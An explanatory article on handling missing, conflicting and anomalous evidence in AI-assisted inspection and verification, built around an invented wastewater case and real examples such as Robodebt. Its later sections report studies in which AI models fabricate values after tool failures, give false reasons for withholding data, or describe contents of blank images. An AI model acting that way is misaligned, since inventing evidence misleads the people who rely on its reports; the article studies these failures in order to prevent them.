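# Handling missing, conflicting and anomalous evidence in AI-assisted inspection and verification

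## What missing, conflicting and anomalous evidence are

Inspection and verification both compare something with a requirement, such as a moulded part with its drawing, a factory's discharge with its permit, or a loan application with the bank's lending policy. Each record, image, measurement, document or statement collected to support a conclusion is an *evidence item*. The formal conclusion, such as compliant, defective or in violation, is the *finding*. AI software now does part of the reading and comparing. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, can read certificates and interview transcripts, and related models can interpret photographs.

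The steps are much the same across fields. At intake, software converts the files into a form that a model can process. Extraction pulls out the relevant facts, such as a date, a concentration or a signature. Comparison checks those facts against the rules and against each other, judgement settles what the result means, and the system records a finding with its reasons. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, describes a compact version from Erste Bank in Austria. A language model read the 90 paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending principles and extracted the rules that an application could satisfy or break. It then checked 11 real applications against a final set of 36 rules, for a total of 396 checks. Each ended in one of five verdicts: compliant (290), a recognised policy exception (41), non-compliant (38), missing information (25) or manual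 review required (2). The last two verdicts allowed the system to end a check without an answer.

In factory visual inspection, cameras or 3D scanners image each product and a model looks for differences from a normal product. In environmental enforcement, officers compile case files from inspection records, monitoring reports, photographs, interview transcripts and company ledgers. In medicines manufacturing, a contaminated raw material, a failed test or a broken machine opens a "deviation" case, and *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) points out that the person who investigates the case is not allowed to approve the corrective plan. Loan and identity checks compare what an applicant declares with documents that should support it.

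### One file, three problems

Take an invented case: a metal-finishing factory that treats its own wastewater and releases it into a river under a permit. An environmental agency has to decide whether the factory treated and discharged its wastewater in April as the permit requires. The file holds five items. (Chemical oxygen demand, in the laboratory report, is a standard measure of organic pollution.)

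| Evidence item | Content |
|---|---|
| Inspector's note | Visit on Tuesday 14 April, 10:20 to 11:40. Production lines running, water flowing at the outlet |
| Production ledger | All lines suspended from 13 to 17 April |
| Electricity log | Hourly use by the treatment plant in April: about 40 kWh in nearly every hour, but about 6 kWh between 01:00 and 04:00 on four nights |
| Laboratory report | Outlet sample of 14 April. Chemical oxygen demand 62 mg/L (limit 100), ammonia 9 mg/L (limit 15). Page 2, with total phosphorus (limit 0.5), is not in the scan |
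| Site photographs | Eight pictures of the treatment tanks and the outlet from the same visit |

*Missing evidence* is a required item that nobody obtained, that nobody can read, or that does not cover the period or object in question. Here the phosphorus result is missing. The agency needs it because the permit limits phosphorus. The two good results on page 1 cannot replace it, since the true value could be 0.1 or 3. Missing evidence of this kind leaves the question open and does not prove that anyone did wrong. A photograph of the production hall would have been useful too, but its absence does not count as missing evidence because no rule required one. When the requirement is to have the document itself, its absence can settle the question. Voboril's checker correctly marked one application non-compliant because the bank's policy required a form on environmental and social risk and the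 section was empty.

Gaps are easy to overlook. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI models that check clinical notes, suggests this is because an omission leaves no text to point to. Gaps are also not always accidental. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that an air-quality monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

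*Conflicting evidence* is two or more items that cannot all be true within their stated error. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models built on real enforcement cases, gives examples of contradictions in a case file, such as a ledger that records every production line as idle on a day when the inspector saw them running, sampling locations that do not match the site photographs, and electricity records that contradict claims of normal treatment. Whether two measurements conflict depends on their stated error. If two meters are each accurate to within 2 mg/L, readings of 41 and 43 mg/L are consistent because a true value of 42 would fit both, but readings of 41 and 48 mg/L conflict because no single value would.

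A conflict carries more information than a gap because it shows that at least one source is wrong, though not which one. The ledger clerk may have entered a planned stoppage that never happened, the inspector may have misdated the note, or someone may have falsified the ledger to hide production. The electricity log shows that the treatment plant drew its usual power on 14 April, but this helps little because the plant could have been treating stored water after production stopped. Database researchers also distinguish gaps from conflicts. In *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System*, Bleiholder and Naumann (2006) use "contradiction" for cases where two sources give different values for the same property, as when one film database dates *Snatch* to 2000 and another to 1999, and "uncertainty" for cases where one source has a value and the other a blank.

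Some items of evidence appear to conflict only because they describe different things. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) studied Chinese air-monitoring stations after private firms took them over from local governments. According to the study's slides, where the local government then gave procurement contracts to the firm monitoring it, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6% but satellite measures did not change. Both series could in principle be right, because a station samples the air at one point and a satellite covers an area. Fisman and colleagues argue that the local governments had captured their monitors, and the contracts make that the more plausible explanation.

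*Anomalous evidence* is an item that differs from the pattern expected for its kind, whether or not anything is wrong. The four nights of low electricity use fit this definition. Operators may have switched off the air blowers to clean them, little water may have come in, or untreated water may have gone into the river, and nothing in the log shows which. Factory inspection has the same difficulty. *ADClaw* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a change of lighting can make a sound surface look faulty, and that a region which looks odd in isolation may be normal for that part. An undamaged part can also be in the wrong place, so a lack of odd-looking regions doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. 科学网's *工程·新视界｜从“报警”到“判断”* (2026), a Chinese notice about a review of factory inspection methods, concludes that the system may need more camera angles, a measurement or a human check before anyone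 confirms a defect.

Anomalous data can look orderly. The patterns that Yang and colleagues simulated in monitoring data include pollutant readings that stay constant for a long time, which is rare in real wastewater.

Whether something is an anomaly or a conflict depends on what else is in the file. If the factory's manager had signed a statement that the treatment plant ran at full load every hour of April, the four quiet nights would conflict with it. Current models are also weak at comparing items. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the five best models scored between 66.5 and 97.3 out of 100 at extracting evidence, but between 22.5 and 29.1 at finding contradictions.

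### Who handles the case, and where it goes

What happens next depends on three parties. The *machine* is the AI models and the ordinary software around them. The *reviewer* is a person who decides the cases the machine refers to them. The *organisation*, here the environmental agency, writes the rules, gives reviewers their authority and is accountable for the findings.

People keep that responsibility when they give work to AI. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter from the US medicines regulator to a Michigan drug maker that had used AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, to write its specifications and procedures. The regulator held that the company had to review such documents for accuracy and compliance, and that failing to do so was a violation, as quoted in the law firm AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again*. According to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical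 engineers, the company had told the agency that it did not know of one legal requirement because its AI agent had never flagged it.

A *route* is what happens to a case next, and there are four:

- To *clear* a case is to let it go forward to a finding on the evidence already in the file. The finding may still be a violation.
- To *request further evidence* is to hold the finding until a named item arrives. For the factory, that is page 2 of the laboratory report.
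- *Referral* passes the case to a human reviewer who decides it within ordinary authority. The clash between the note and the ledger is a natural candidate.
- *Escalation* passes the case to someone with more authority or expertise, often with a hold on the item or activity. If the reviewer came to suspect a forged ledger, the case would go to an official who can order the factory to stop discharging.

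One file can need several routes at once. The laboratory can resend its page while a reviewer telephones the inspector.

### How a machine makes a problem disappear

A system can also remove a gap, conflict or anomaly by itself, before anyone sees it. This *automatic resolution* takes four forms: filling in, choosing, averaging and discarding. Each destroys information that a reviewer might have wanted. Most have been standard practice in databases for decades. *Data Fusion* (Dong and Naumann, 2009) lists strategies such as "trust your friends" (take the preferred source's value), "cry with the wolves" (take the most common value) and "meet in the middle" (take the average). It also lists "pass it on", which leaves the conflict to the user.

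Filling in replaces a missing value with a plausible one. A system might enter 0.3 mg/L for the factory's phosphorus because similar factories report about that much, and later readers would take the number for a laboratory result. They would not know that nobody had measured it, so they could learn nothing from the missing measurement. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study American areas that monitored their air once every six days, and found the air significantly worse on the unmonitored days. Suppose, with invented figures, that pollution is 30 on the monitored day and 36 on each of the other five. The true average is 35, but filling the five blank days with the monitored day's value gives 30, an error that favours the polluter.

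Choosing one source's version discards the disagreement, and with it the warning that some source is unreliable. A rule that prefers inspectors' notes to company ledgers would record the factory as operating on 14 April. That is probably correct, but the record would no longer show that the ledger may be false. Dong and Naumann explain that no simple rule for choosing is safe, because accurate sources make mistakes, the newest value may be wrong, and the most common value may be out of date or copied. In their example, five sources name a researcher's employer. One is right and one names another company, but a majority vote picks the wrong employer because the other three share a mistake that two of them copied from the third.

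Averaging produces a value that no source need have reported, so there is usually no tracing it back to an origin, as Bleiholder and Naumann observe. It also destroys the spread. ADClaw, the inspection agent of Wu and colleagues, combines the anomaly scores from its tools into a weighted average,

$$s_h = \frac{\sum_e w_e q_e \tilde{s}_e}{\sum_e w_e q_e},$$

where $\tilde{s}_e$ is a tool's calibrated score for the suspected defect $h$, $w_e$ a fixed weight for the tool and $q_e$ the quality of that result. With equal weights and quality, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, and so do two scores of 0.5, although the tools flatly disagree in one case and agree in the other. The system therefore also computes the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.4 for the disagreeing pair and 0 for the agreeing pair, and does not accept the defect if the figure exceeds a threshold. Conflicting or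 missing evidence sends it back for another check.

Discarding an item also removes any sign that something stood out. If the system drops the four quiet nights as meter noise, the factory's electricity log for April looks flawless. If it throws out both the note and the ledger as unreliable, it replaces conflicting evidence with missing evidence.

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined several of these. The government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with what their employers had declared. According to the public inquiry (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023), when a recipient did not respond, the scheme often divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights under review. It raised a debt for any fortnight in which this average exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit.

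A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefit and truthfully report no income. If the employer's entry covers the whole year, averaging puts A$1,000 into every fortnight, including the thirteen without work, and this alone can create a debt. Peter Whiteford, the social security expert quoted in ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, found that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings over the period. The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

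Some automatic resolution is legitimate. In one of the test cases by Yang and colleagues, an official report averages three phosphate readings from the same outlet, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.87 mg/L, to 0.87. All three exceed the limit of 0.5, the differences between them are trivial, and the report still shows the original readings. Bleiholder and Naumann also consider it reasonable to take a value from one source where another has a blank, provided no two values contradict each other. When a workflow may resolve values like this unsupervised depends on the stakes and on rules the organisation sets beforehand.

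Sending everything to people takes a lot of their time. In *From Paper to Structured JSON*, Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova (2026) estimate that the quality review of a single medicine batch record, often more than 100 pages, takes about three hours. They work for a company that sells software for this, but the order of magnitude is plausible. At that rate, a plant that makes 100 batches a month would need 3,600 hours of review a year, or roughly two full-time reviewers.

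A machine that flags too much brings back some of that work for reviewers. Voboril's loan checker gave a verdict other than "compliant" in 106 of 396 checks, or nearly ten per application, though some of these raised the same matter under related rules. Some were wrong, but Voboril prefers the extra follow-up work to overlooked violations. Most of the 25 "missing information" verdicts arose because a rule referred to another document that the checker could not open. Giving the checker access to those documents would probably remove many of these flags without taking any reviewer time.

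## Specifying the evidence a case needs and checking that it arrived

A checker can detect a missing document only if it has a list of what to expect. Without one, an AI model that reads the factory's file has no basis for flagging that the phosphorus result is missing. The organisation can fix this with little effort by writing down which items the case needs before anyone opens the file. Ordinary code, which follows fixed rules and gives the same output every time, then compares this *required-evidence list* with what arrived. A model judges the case only after that comparison.

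American wastewater regulation already works roughly this way. A discharge permit sets which pollutants the operator must measure, how and how often to sample, and when each discharge monitoring report (DMR) is due. Guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2023), requires every report to match the permit exactly. Under EPA's *DMR Reporting Violations* (2024), a value still missing 30 days after its due date generates a violation. One day later, EPA puts a wholly missing report in Category I, the more serious class, and a partly missing one in Category II. These are violations of the duty to report and do not show whether the water was clean.

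### Writing the list

Each row of the list names an item, its source, the period it must cover, a quality floor (the minimum condition in which the item counts) and any permitted substitute. For the factory's April file, the agency might write:

| Item | Source | Period | Quality floor | Permitted substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet results for chemical oxygen demand, ammonia and total phosphorus | Accredited laboratory | One sample taken in April | Every page, with units; detection limit below the permit limit | The laboratory's electronic record of the same analysis |
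| Electricity use of the treatment plant | Plant's meter | Every hour, 1 to 30 April | 720 readings, with blanks left blank | Electricity supplier's copy |
| Production ledger | Factory | All 30 days | One entry per line per day | Original shift sheets |
| Inspection note | Agency's inspector | One visit in April | Date, start and end times, signature | None |
| Photographs of tanks and outlet | Agency's inspector | The same visit | Every tank in view, time recorded | Photographs from a second visit, labelled as such |

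The period column matters because the items of evidence cover different lengths of time. The electricity log covers 720 hours, but the laboratory sample covers one moment on 14 April, so even a complete file would not prove that the water was clean on the other 29 days. The agency accepted that limit when it chose how often the factory must sample.

The quality floor stops an item from counting merely because it exists. For example, a laboratory method has a detection limit, the lowest concentration it can reliably pick up. If the detection limit for phosphorus were 1 mg/L, a result of "not detected" could not show compliance with a permit limit of 0.5 mg/L.

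Substitutes need approval in advance, because otherwise whoever is short of an item will use whatever is at hand. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying how AI agents must behave, classes them as "derivable subject to approval", meaning that the people responsible for the data and for the subject must agree to the calculation or replacement source before the software may use it. A substitute can also look more independent than it is. The factory's monthly summary might give a phosphorus figure, but if a clerk copied it from the laboratory report, the figure cannot confirm that report. *Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about business checks, where two suppliers repeating one error do not count as two confirmations. Lessard and colleagues work for a company that sells verification services, but the point holds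 regardless.

Song also recommends studying real records before finalizing the list, since a source's official format does not show how its staff use it. The questions to answer are how the source records a true zero, a blank, a missing row and a failed reading, which sites and months it covers, and whether the software can open the files under its own account rather than the analyst's. The loan checker at Erste Bank had rules that referred to documents it could not open.

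### Running the check

The code then works through the list:

1. Generate one row for each expected item from the permit and the calendar, without looking at the file. For April that means three pollutant results, 720 meter readings, 30 days of ledger entries, one note and one set of photographs.
2. Search for each item and record how the search ended.
3. Compare dates and count readings against the period.
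4. Test the quality floor, including units, page counts and detection limits.
5. Where a row fails, look for the permitted substitute. If there is one, use it under its own name, so that nobody later mistakes it for the original.
6. If a required row is still empty, hold the finding and name the row.

The laboratory report in the factory's file fails two checks. It has only one of the two pages indicated in its footer, and it gives results for only two of the three pollutants. The missing phosphorus result now appears as an empty row.

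The check establishes only that items arrived in usable form, so everything else passes, including the ledger that may be false. The check also depends on the items having been read correctly. Reading a scanned page usually takes a model, and models sometimes invent values that aren't on the page, so this step needs its own safeguards.

### Why a blank is not a zero

For each row the code stores an *evidence status*, separately from any value.

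| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The item arrived and meets the quality floor | The electricity log |
| Confirmed absent | A search that would have found the item found nothing | The laboratory states that it never analysed phosphorus |
| Not obtained | The item has not arrived, or the search failed | Page 2 of the laboratory report |
| Unreadable | The item arrived but nobody can make it out | A scan of page 2 that is too dark |
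| Disputed | Another item contradicts it | The ledger entry for 14 April, once someone compares it with the inspector's note |
| Not applicable | The requirement does not arise | An outlet sample in a month without discharge |

People most often confuse "confirmed absent" with "not obtained". Song separates a search that worked and found nothing from a search that failed, and adds that even a successful search proves absence only if the source covers the thing sought. For example, if the agency finds no April complaints about the factory in a register whose last entry is from March, it can't conclude that there were none.

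Many programs turn a blank into 0 by default, which can make a factory look better or worse than it is. If a blank phosphorus result becomes 0 mg/L, the best possible result, the factory passes. A blank meter reading that becomes 0 kWh makes the treatment plant look switched off, which puts the factory under suspicion. (The four quiet nights are different, because the meter did record a low reading.) A blank in a field for defects may mean that the inspector found none or that the camera failed.

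American discharge reports use "no data indicator" (NODI) codes to explain why a number is missing. EPA (2022) lists more than 25 of them, including frozen conditions, a lost sample, equipment failure and laboratory error. *NODI Codes Explained*, from Arizona's environment department (ADEQ), gives examples. "Below detection limit" fits a chlorine result too low for the laboratory's method to detect, "no discharge" fits a site that sent all its water for reuse, and "failed to sample" covers a laboratory that left a pollutant out of its analysis. Without the codes, all three would be blanks in a column of numbers, although the first is a good result, the second is a period with nothing to measure, and the third is missing evidence. Guidance from the Vermont Agency of Natural Resources also puts a laboratory result of 0 under the below-detection heading, which is sensible because a reading of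 0 shows only that the concentration was too low to measure.

Song built a small test of the error of treating a missing value as zero, using a program that divides a 600 kW power demand between two data centres, F-A and F-B. F-B can take 400 kW. In one case the record for F-A is missing, and in the other it gives a verified capacity of zero. A version of the program that used a common programming shorthand to replace a missing record with 0 allocated 400 kW and left 200 kW unserved in both cases.

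That output is correct for the verified zero. For the missing record, the 200 kW shortage is unsupported. F-A might have had plenty of room (it had 1,000 kW in another of Song's tests), so the real shortfall could have been anything from 0 to 200 kW. Song's corrected version still reported the 200 kW shortage for the verified zero. For the missing record, it returned "insufficient evidence", named F-A and withheld the allocation.

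Anyone copying this test should include both the missing record and the verified zero, because a program that refuses every case would pass the first and only the second would expose it. The test did not involve an AI model, and Song wrote the three test cases to make the fault visible, so the result shows how the error happens but not how often. But Song warns that an AI model summarising the faulty output would confidently report that capacity had run out.

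### When evidence goes missing for a reason

A status records that an item is missing, but the reason it is missing affects which inferences are justified. Statisticians group these reasons into three classes, which date back to Donald Rubin's work in 1976.

Data are *missing completely at random* when the gap has nothing to do with the case. If the agency's scanner drops one page in 500, whatever is printed on it, the agency loses information but the remaining pages are a fair sample. Data are confusingly called *missing at random* when the gaps depend only on things the agency has recorded. For example, small factories might miss more reports than large ones because they have fewer staff, while among factories of the same size, dirty ones miss no more than clean ones. Comparing factories of the same size then removes the bias caused by the missing reports.

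Data are *missing not at random* when the gap depends on what the data would have shown, even after such comparisons. An operator creates such a gap by switching off a meter before releasing dirty water, and filling it with typical values hides the release. Inspectors cannot tell from the remaining data which of the last two classes applies, because the readings that would settle it are missing. They need outside information, such as the satellite measurements that showed dirtier air on unmonitored days in the United States.

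Where missingness does depend on violation, a gap is itself weak evidence, and a worked example gives a sense of how weak. Suppose that 2% of sites are in violation, and that in a given month monitors go offline at 30% of violating sites and 5% of compliant ones. The figures are invented. Out of 10,000 sites, 200 are in violation and 60 of those go offline. The other 9,800 comply, and 490 of those go offline. The chance that an offline site is in violation is therefore

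$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{offline}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.30}{0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.006}{0.055} \approx 0.109,$$

or about 11%, up from 2%.

An agency that issued findings against all 550 offline sites would be wrong about 490 of them. If it ignored the gaps, it would pass over 60 of the 200 violators. Asking each site for an explanation and a backup reading means about nine enquiries for every violator among them, which seems a fair price for a question. (What to make of a site that never replies is a separate problem.)

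The 11% is sensitive to how often monitors fail at compliant sites, a rate that agencies rarely know well. If that rate is 15%, the 11% falls to about 4%. If it equals the rate at violating sites, an offline monitor is not evidence either way and the probability stays at 2%. Repeated gaps are also easy to double count. Two offline months would raise the probability to 42% if they were independent, but one broken part can easily cause both. A reason code does not settle why a monitor was offline, because the operator under inspection chooses the code. A repair invoice would be better evidence than an entry of "sampling equipment failure".

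### One year's income, seven fortnights

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the evidence that arrived covered a different period from the one the check needed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which the two sides in a test case drew up together, gives the figures for Deanna Amato, a student who worked while receiving Austudy, a benefit that depends on income in each fortnight. To check her payments from 21 March to 26 June 2012, the department needed seven fortnightly incomes. It had only one figure from the tax office, A$24,811 for the year from July 2011.

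The department also had Amato's own reports of her income for that whole period. But its instructions barred staff from using a recipient's earlier reports unless they could verify them in conversation with the person. Amato had moved house, so the letters went to an old address, and after two unanswered phone calls an officer applied the average. The average therefore replaced fortnightly figures that the department already held but had excluded under its own rules.

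The department divided A$24,811 by 366 days to get A$67.79 a day, or A$949.05 a fortnight, and replaced every fortnightly income she had declared with that figure. It calculated a debt of A$2,924.28 and added a penalty of A$291.10. In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund, A$1,709.87.

Amato had received two payments for the period, A$2,399.37 and A$482.83, totalling A$2,882.20. The department claimed to have overpaid her by more than that total, partly because it had counted a fortnight for which she had received nothing. A later check caught this error and cut the debt to A$2,504.42. A single line of code comparing the debt with the payments would have stopped the original claim.

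Amato sued in June 2019. On 9 July the department wrote to her employer and her bank. It received information from the employer in seven days and from the bank in fourteen. With that evidence it found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight, underpaid her by A$3.81 in another, and underpaid her by A$482.83 in the fortnight for which it had paid her nothing. The net underpayment was A$485.16.

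The department used to make such enquiries routinely. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by Australia's acting ombudsman, lists ending them as one of the scheme's main efficiencies. The department had been investigating about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, and expected to make about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. In five complaints that Glenn describes, reassessment reduced debts totalling A$16,211 to A$1,210. People who complain are not a representative sample, and averaging sometimes worked in the recipient's favour. The department could not say how often it overstated debts, or by how much, because it had never modelled this.

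Even so, Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department at the time. But in Amato's case, Justice Davies said there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, according to the order quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. The court's standard is better for verification, because even a correct calculation is irrelevant if its input covers the wrong period. On a required-evidence list, an annual total would have failed the period test before anyone calculated a debt. Following several class actions, the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), and in June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million.

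### A record that nobody created

The department could use the calendar to work out how many fortnights of records to expect. Other records exist only if somebody creates them after an event, and if nobody does, the file still looks complete.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, tore off a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that the four bolts that should have held the plug were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. In September 2023, someone at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that a supplier's mechanics could replace five faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" for opening the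 plug, which would have listed the steps for restoring it, including the bolts, and the signatures needed at the end, including a quality inspector's.

Nobody created a removal record for the plug. On the evening of 19 September someone closed it without its bolts. The next day an inspector signed off the work plan that included the rivet repair. She later told investigators that this had involved checking that the listed steps had signatures, not looking at the aircraft. Without a removal record there was no step for the plug, so nothing prompted anyone to inspect it.

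The evidence that a removal record should exist was in another system, a message tracker that Boeing staff used to follow up on production line problems. Its entries did not count as production records. On 17 September, staff noted in the tracker that any removal would need a removal record first. At 07:00 the next day, they wrote "door is being opened by mechanic". If software had compared the tracker with the removal records that night, it could have raised a query while the plug was still open.

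The rivet repair order could have served the same purpose. According to the inspector, the correct process was to assign someone, when that order was created, to decide whether the work required a removal and to verify that the record was attached. The planned work would then have determined whether to expect a record, without relying on the memory of whoever opened the plug.

A review after the accident found paperwork for 62 openings or removals of such plugs, on 28 aircraft, since 2018. All 62 had removal records, but this does not establish perfect compliance, because a search that starts from paperwork cannot find an opening that left none. To learn how often the record is missing, an auditor has to start from another source, such as repair orders, messages or the logs of who entered the aircraft.

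A list of required evidence therefore has to be based on a source independent of the people who supply the records. For the factory's monthly reports, the permit and the calendar show which reports should exist. For records triggered by events, the agency needs separate evidence that the event happened. If the permit required the factory to log every stoppage of its air blowers, the agency could not tell from the log alone that an entry was missing, but each of the four quiet nights in the electricity data would give it a reason to look for one.

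The rule for when a record is due must also be usable. Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long, and NTSB found that it gave more exceptions than directions. The tracker entries were free text. A language model could read them for signs that someone had opened or removed a part, and ordinary code could then look for the matching record. Some alerts would be false, because staff also write about work that they later cancel. The software would still miss any event that nobody mentioned, so a physical check is worth having too. Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems have designed devices that keep the cabin wall panel from fitting until someone secures the plug, and lanyards that leave a removed bolt hanging in plain view.

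## Preventing AI models from inventing evidence they did not receive

Ordinary code can detect that page 2 of the factory's laboratory report never arrived, but a model asked for the phosphorus result on that page may still supply one. This is *fabrication*, in which a model reports a value or observation that is not in the evidence it received. Fabrication does more harm than a gap because people mistake the invented result for a measurement, so nobody calls the laboratory for the missing page.

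AI agents get most of their evidence through *tools*, programs that open a file, query a database or search a register for the model. Tools fail often, and researchers have begun to break them on purpose and record how the model responds.

### When a tool fails

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that each took two to seven tool calls, such as totalling the revenue in a file. The agents worked with real files, a real database and a small web server. In each run, the researchers made one call fail in one of nine ways, such as refusing access, timing out or returning only some of the rows. Every task had a known answer and a second way to reach it, so an agent could in principle recover. Across the 2,100 runs, a separate model graded each final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure, such as a report that the data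 were unavailable.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it made something up in about half of its failures, compared with about one in six for DeepSeek-V4.

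The kind of fault mattered somewhat more than the choice of agent, though neither explained much of the variation between runs. When a tool refused access, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and reported the problem in 78.1%. When a tool returned partial data with a success message, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true total was $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the fabrication rate for data that were actually cut, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

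A follow-up experiment made the same call fail at the same point and varied only the response agents received. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit refusal.

In the mechanism that Kaynar and colleagues call *silent ingestion*, an agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it, without retrying or mentioning the problem, and bases its answer on it. The results count against another explanation, that agents fabricate after many failed attempts, as they run out of steps. When data came back partial or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Across all the faults that no retry could fix, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or never. This does not show that retrying reduces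 fabrication, since an agent that retries has usually noticed the problem already.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds after a tool call fails. They wrote 1,024 requests for a value that only a tool could provide, such as an account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin result. They forced the model to call the tool and made every call fail. In two of the eight kinds of failure, the tool reported an error. In the other six, called *unsignalled failures*, it reported success but returned nothing usable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value or gave a false reason for withholding one, such as a nonexistent privacy policy.

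Their main analysis covers 688 requests to one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under a typical business prompt. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers. When the tool reported success, the rate depended on what stood in place of the value:

| What the tool returned as a "success" | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| The word "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | 23.3% |
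| An out-of-date record or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A record without the requested field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Overall, 14.10% of failures led to a false answer, but that figure depends on the test's equal mix of eight kinds of failure. Across the six unsignalled kinds, the average was 18.8%. Some of these false answers repeat the garbled or redacted text as if it were the value. A person would usually notice that, but a program reading the answer might not.

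The two experiments produced very different results for incomplete data, with 3.5% dishonest answers in one and 38.3% fabrication in the other. The difference probably depends on whether the model could see that data was missing. Sethi and colleagues cut off the response before the requested value, which left an obvious gap. Kaynar and colleagues returned plausible rows that an agent could add up, with no sign that others were missing. The factory's scanned report resembles the first case because the phosphorus result is visibly absent, while an electricity log that stops halfway through the month resembles the second.

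They also differ on failures that the tool did report, with no dishonest answers in one and a 15.3% fabrication rate after refused access in the other. The longer tasks may explain the difference, since an agent that could not open one file still had other material to build an answer from. An error message therefore helps a great deal but does not guarantee an honest report.

Empty search results cause a different problem, because "nothing found" is often correct. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tested commercial data services from 27 vendors. For companies of a certain size, one people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president". It reported success both times, although it did not recognise the longer term. When the company size contained a hyphen instead of the expected comma, the service ignored the size filter and returned 160,884 people,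 the same number as with no size given.

Twelve models then used services of this kind for ordinary requests. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended on an empty result, the model told the user that no such records existed, sometimes with a caveat. In 12%, it invented a figure. One model received nothing but answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at American companies. In 11 of the 94 runs, the model tried again with a different value, but none of those runs recovered any records.

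Better models would not have helped much here, because nobody had told them which terms the service accepted. When the service's description gave only one example of an accepted term, the models chose an unrecognised term in 88 of 88 attempts. When the experimenters supplied the full list in a form that software could enforce, the models did so in 0 of 89. The experimenters are affiliated with the company whose software connected the models to the vendors, but any organisation can do the same for its own registers. If the environmental agency's complaints register uses the category "effluent", a search for "wastewater" will find nothing, however many complaints there are.

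Neither Kaynar and colleagues nor Sethi and colleagues tested the strongest models available in late 2026, and several of the models they tested are small. Stronger models will probably do better when a failure leaves a visible sign. Written reasoning already helps. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. There is less reason to expect progress when the data look complete. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated the least overall but still did so in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

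### Answers about pictures nobody supplied

Suppose a photograph of a tank fails to upload and the model receives a black rectangle instead. If an inspector asks whether there is foam on the tank, the model may describe a light brown layer along one edge. Researchers call it a *mirage* when a model treats a missing or unrelated picture as if it were the evidence. This differs from ordinary hallucination, in which the model adds a false detail when describing the right picture.

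Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, put 1,000 questions about images to each of nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They repeated each question with a black image and with an unrelated picture. Six of the nine give an idea of the range:

| Model | Correct with the real image | Invented an answer for a black image | Asserted objects absent from an unrelated image |
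|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 9.7% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69.9% | 45.8% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1% | 14.2% | 37.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 91.0% | 54.2% |

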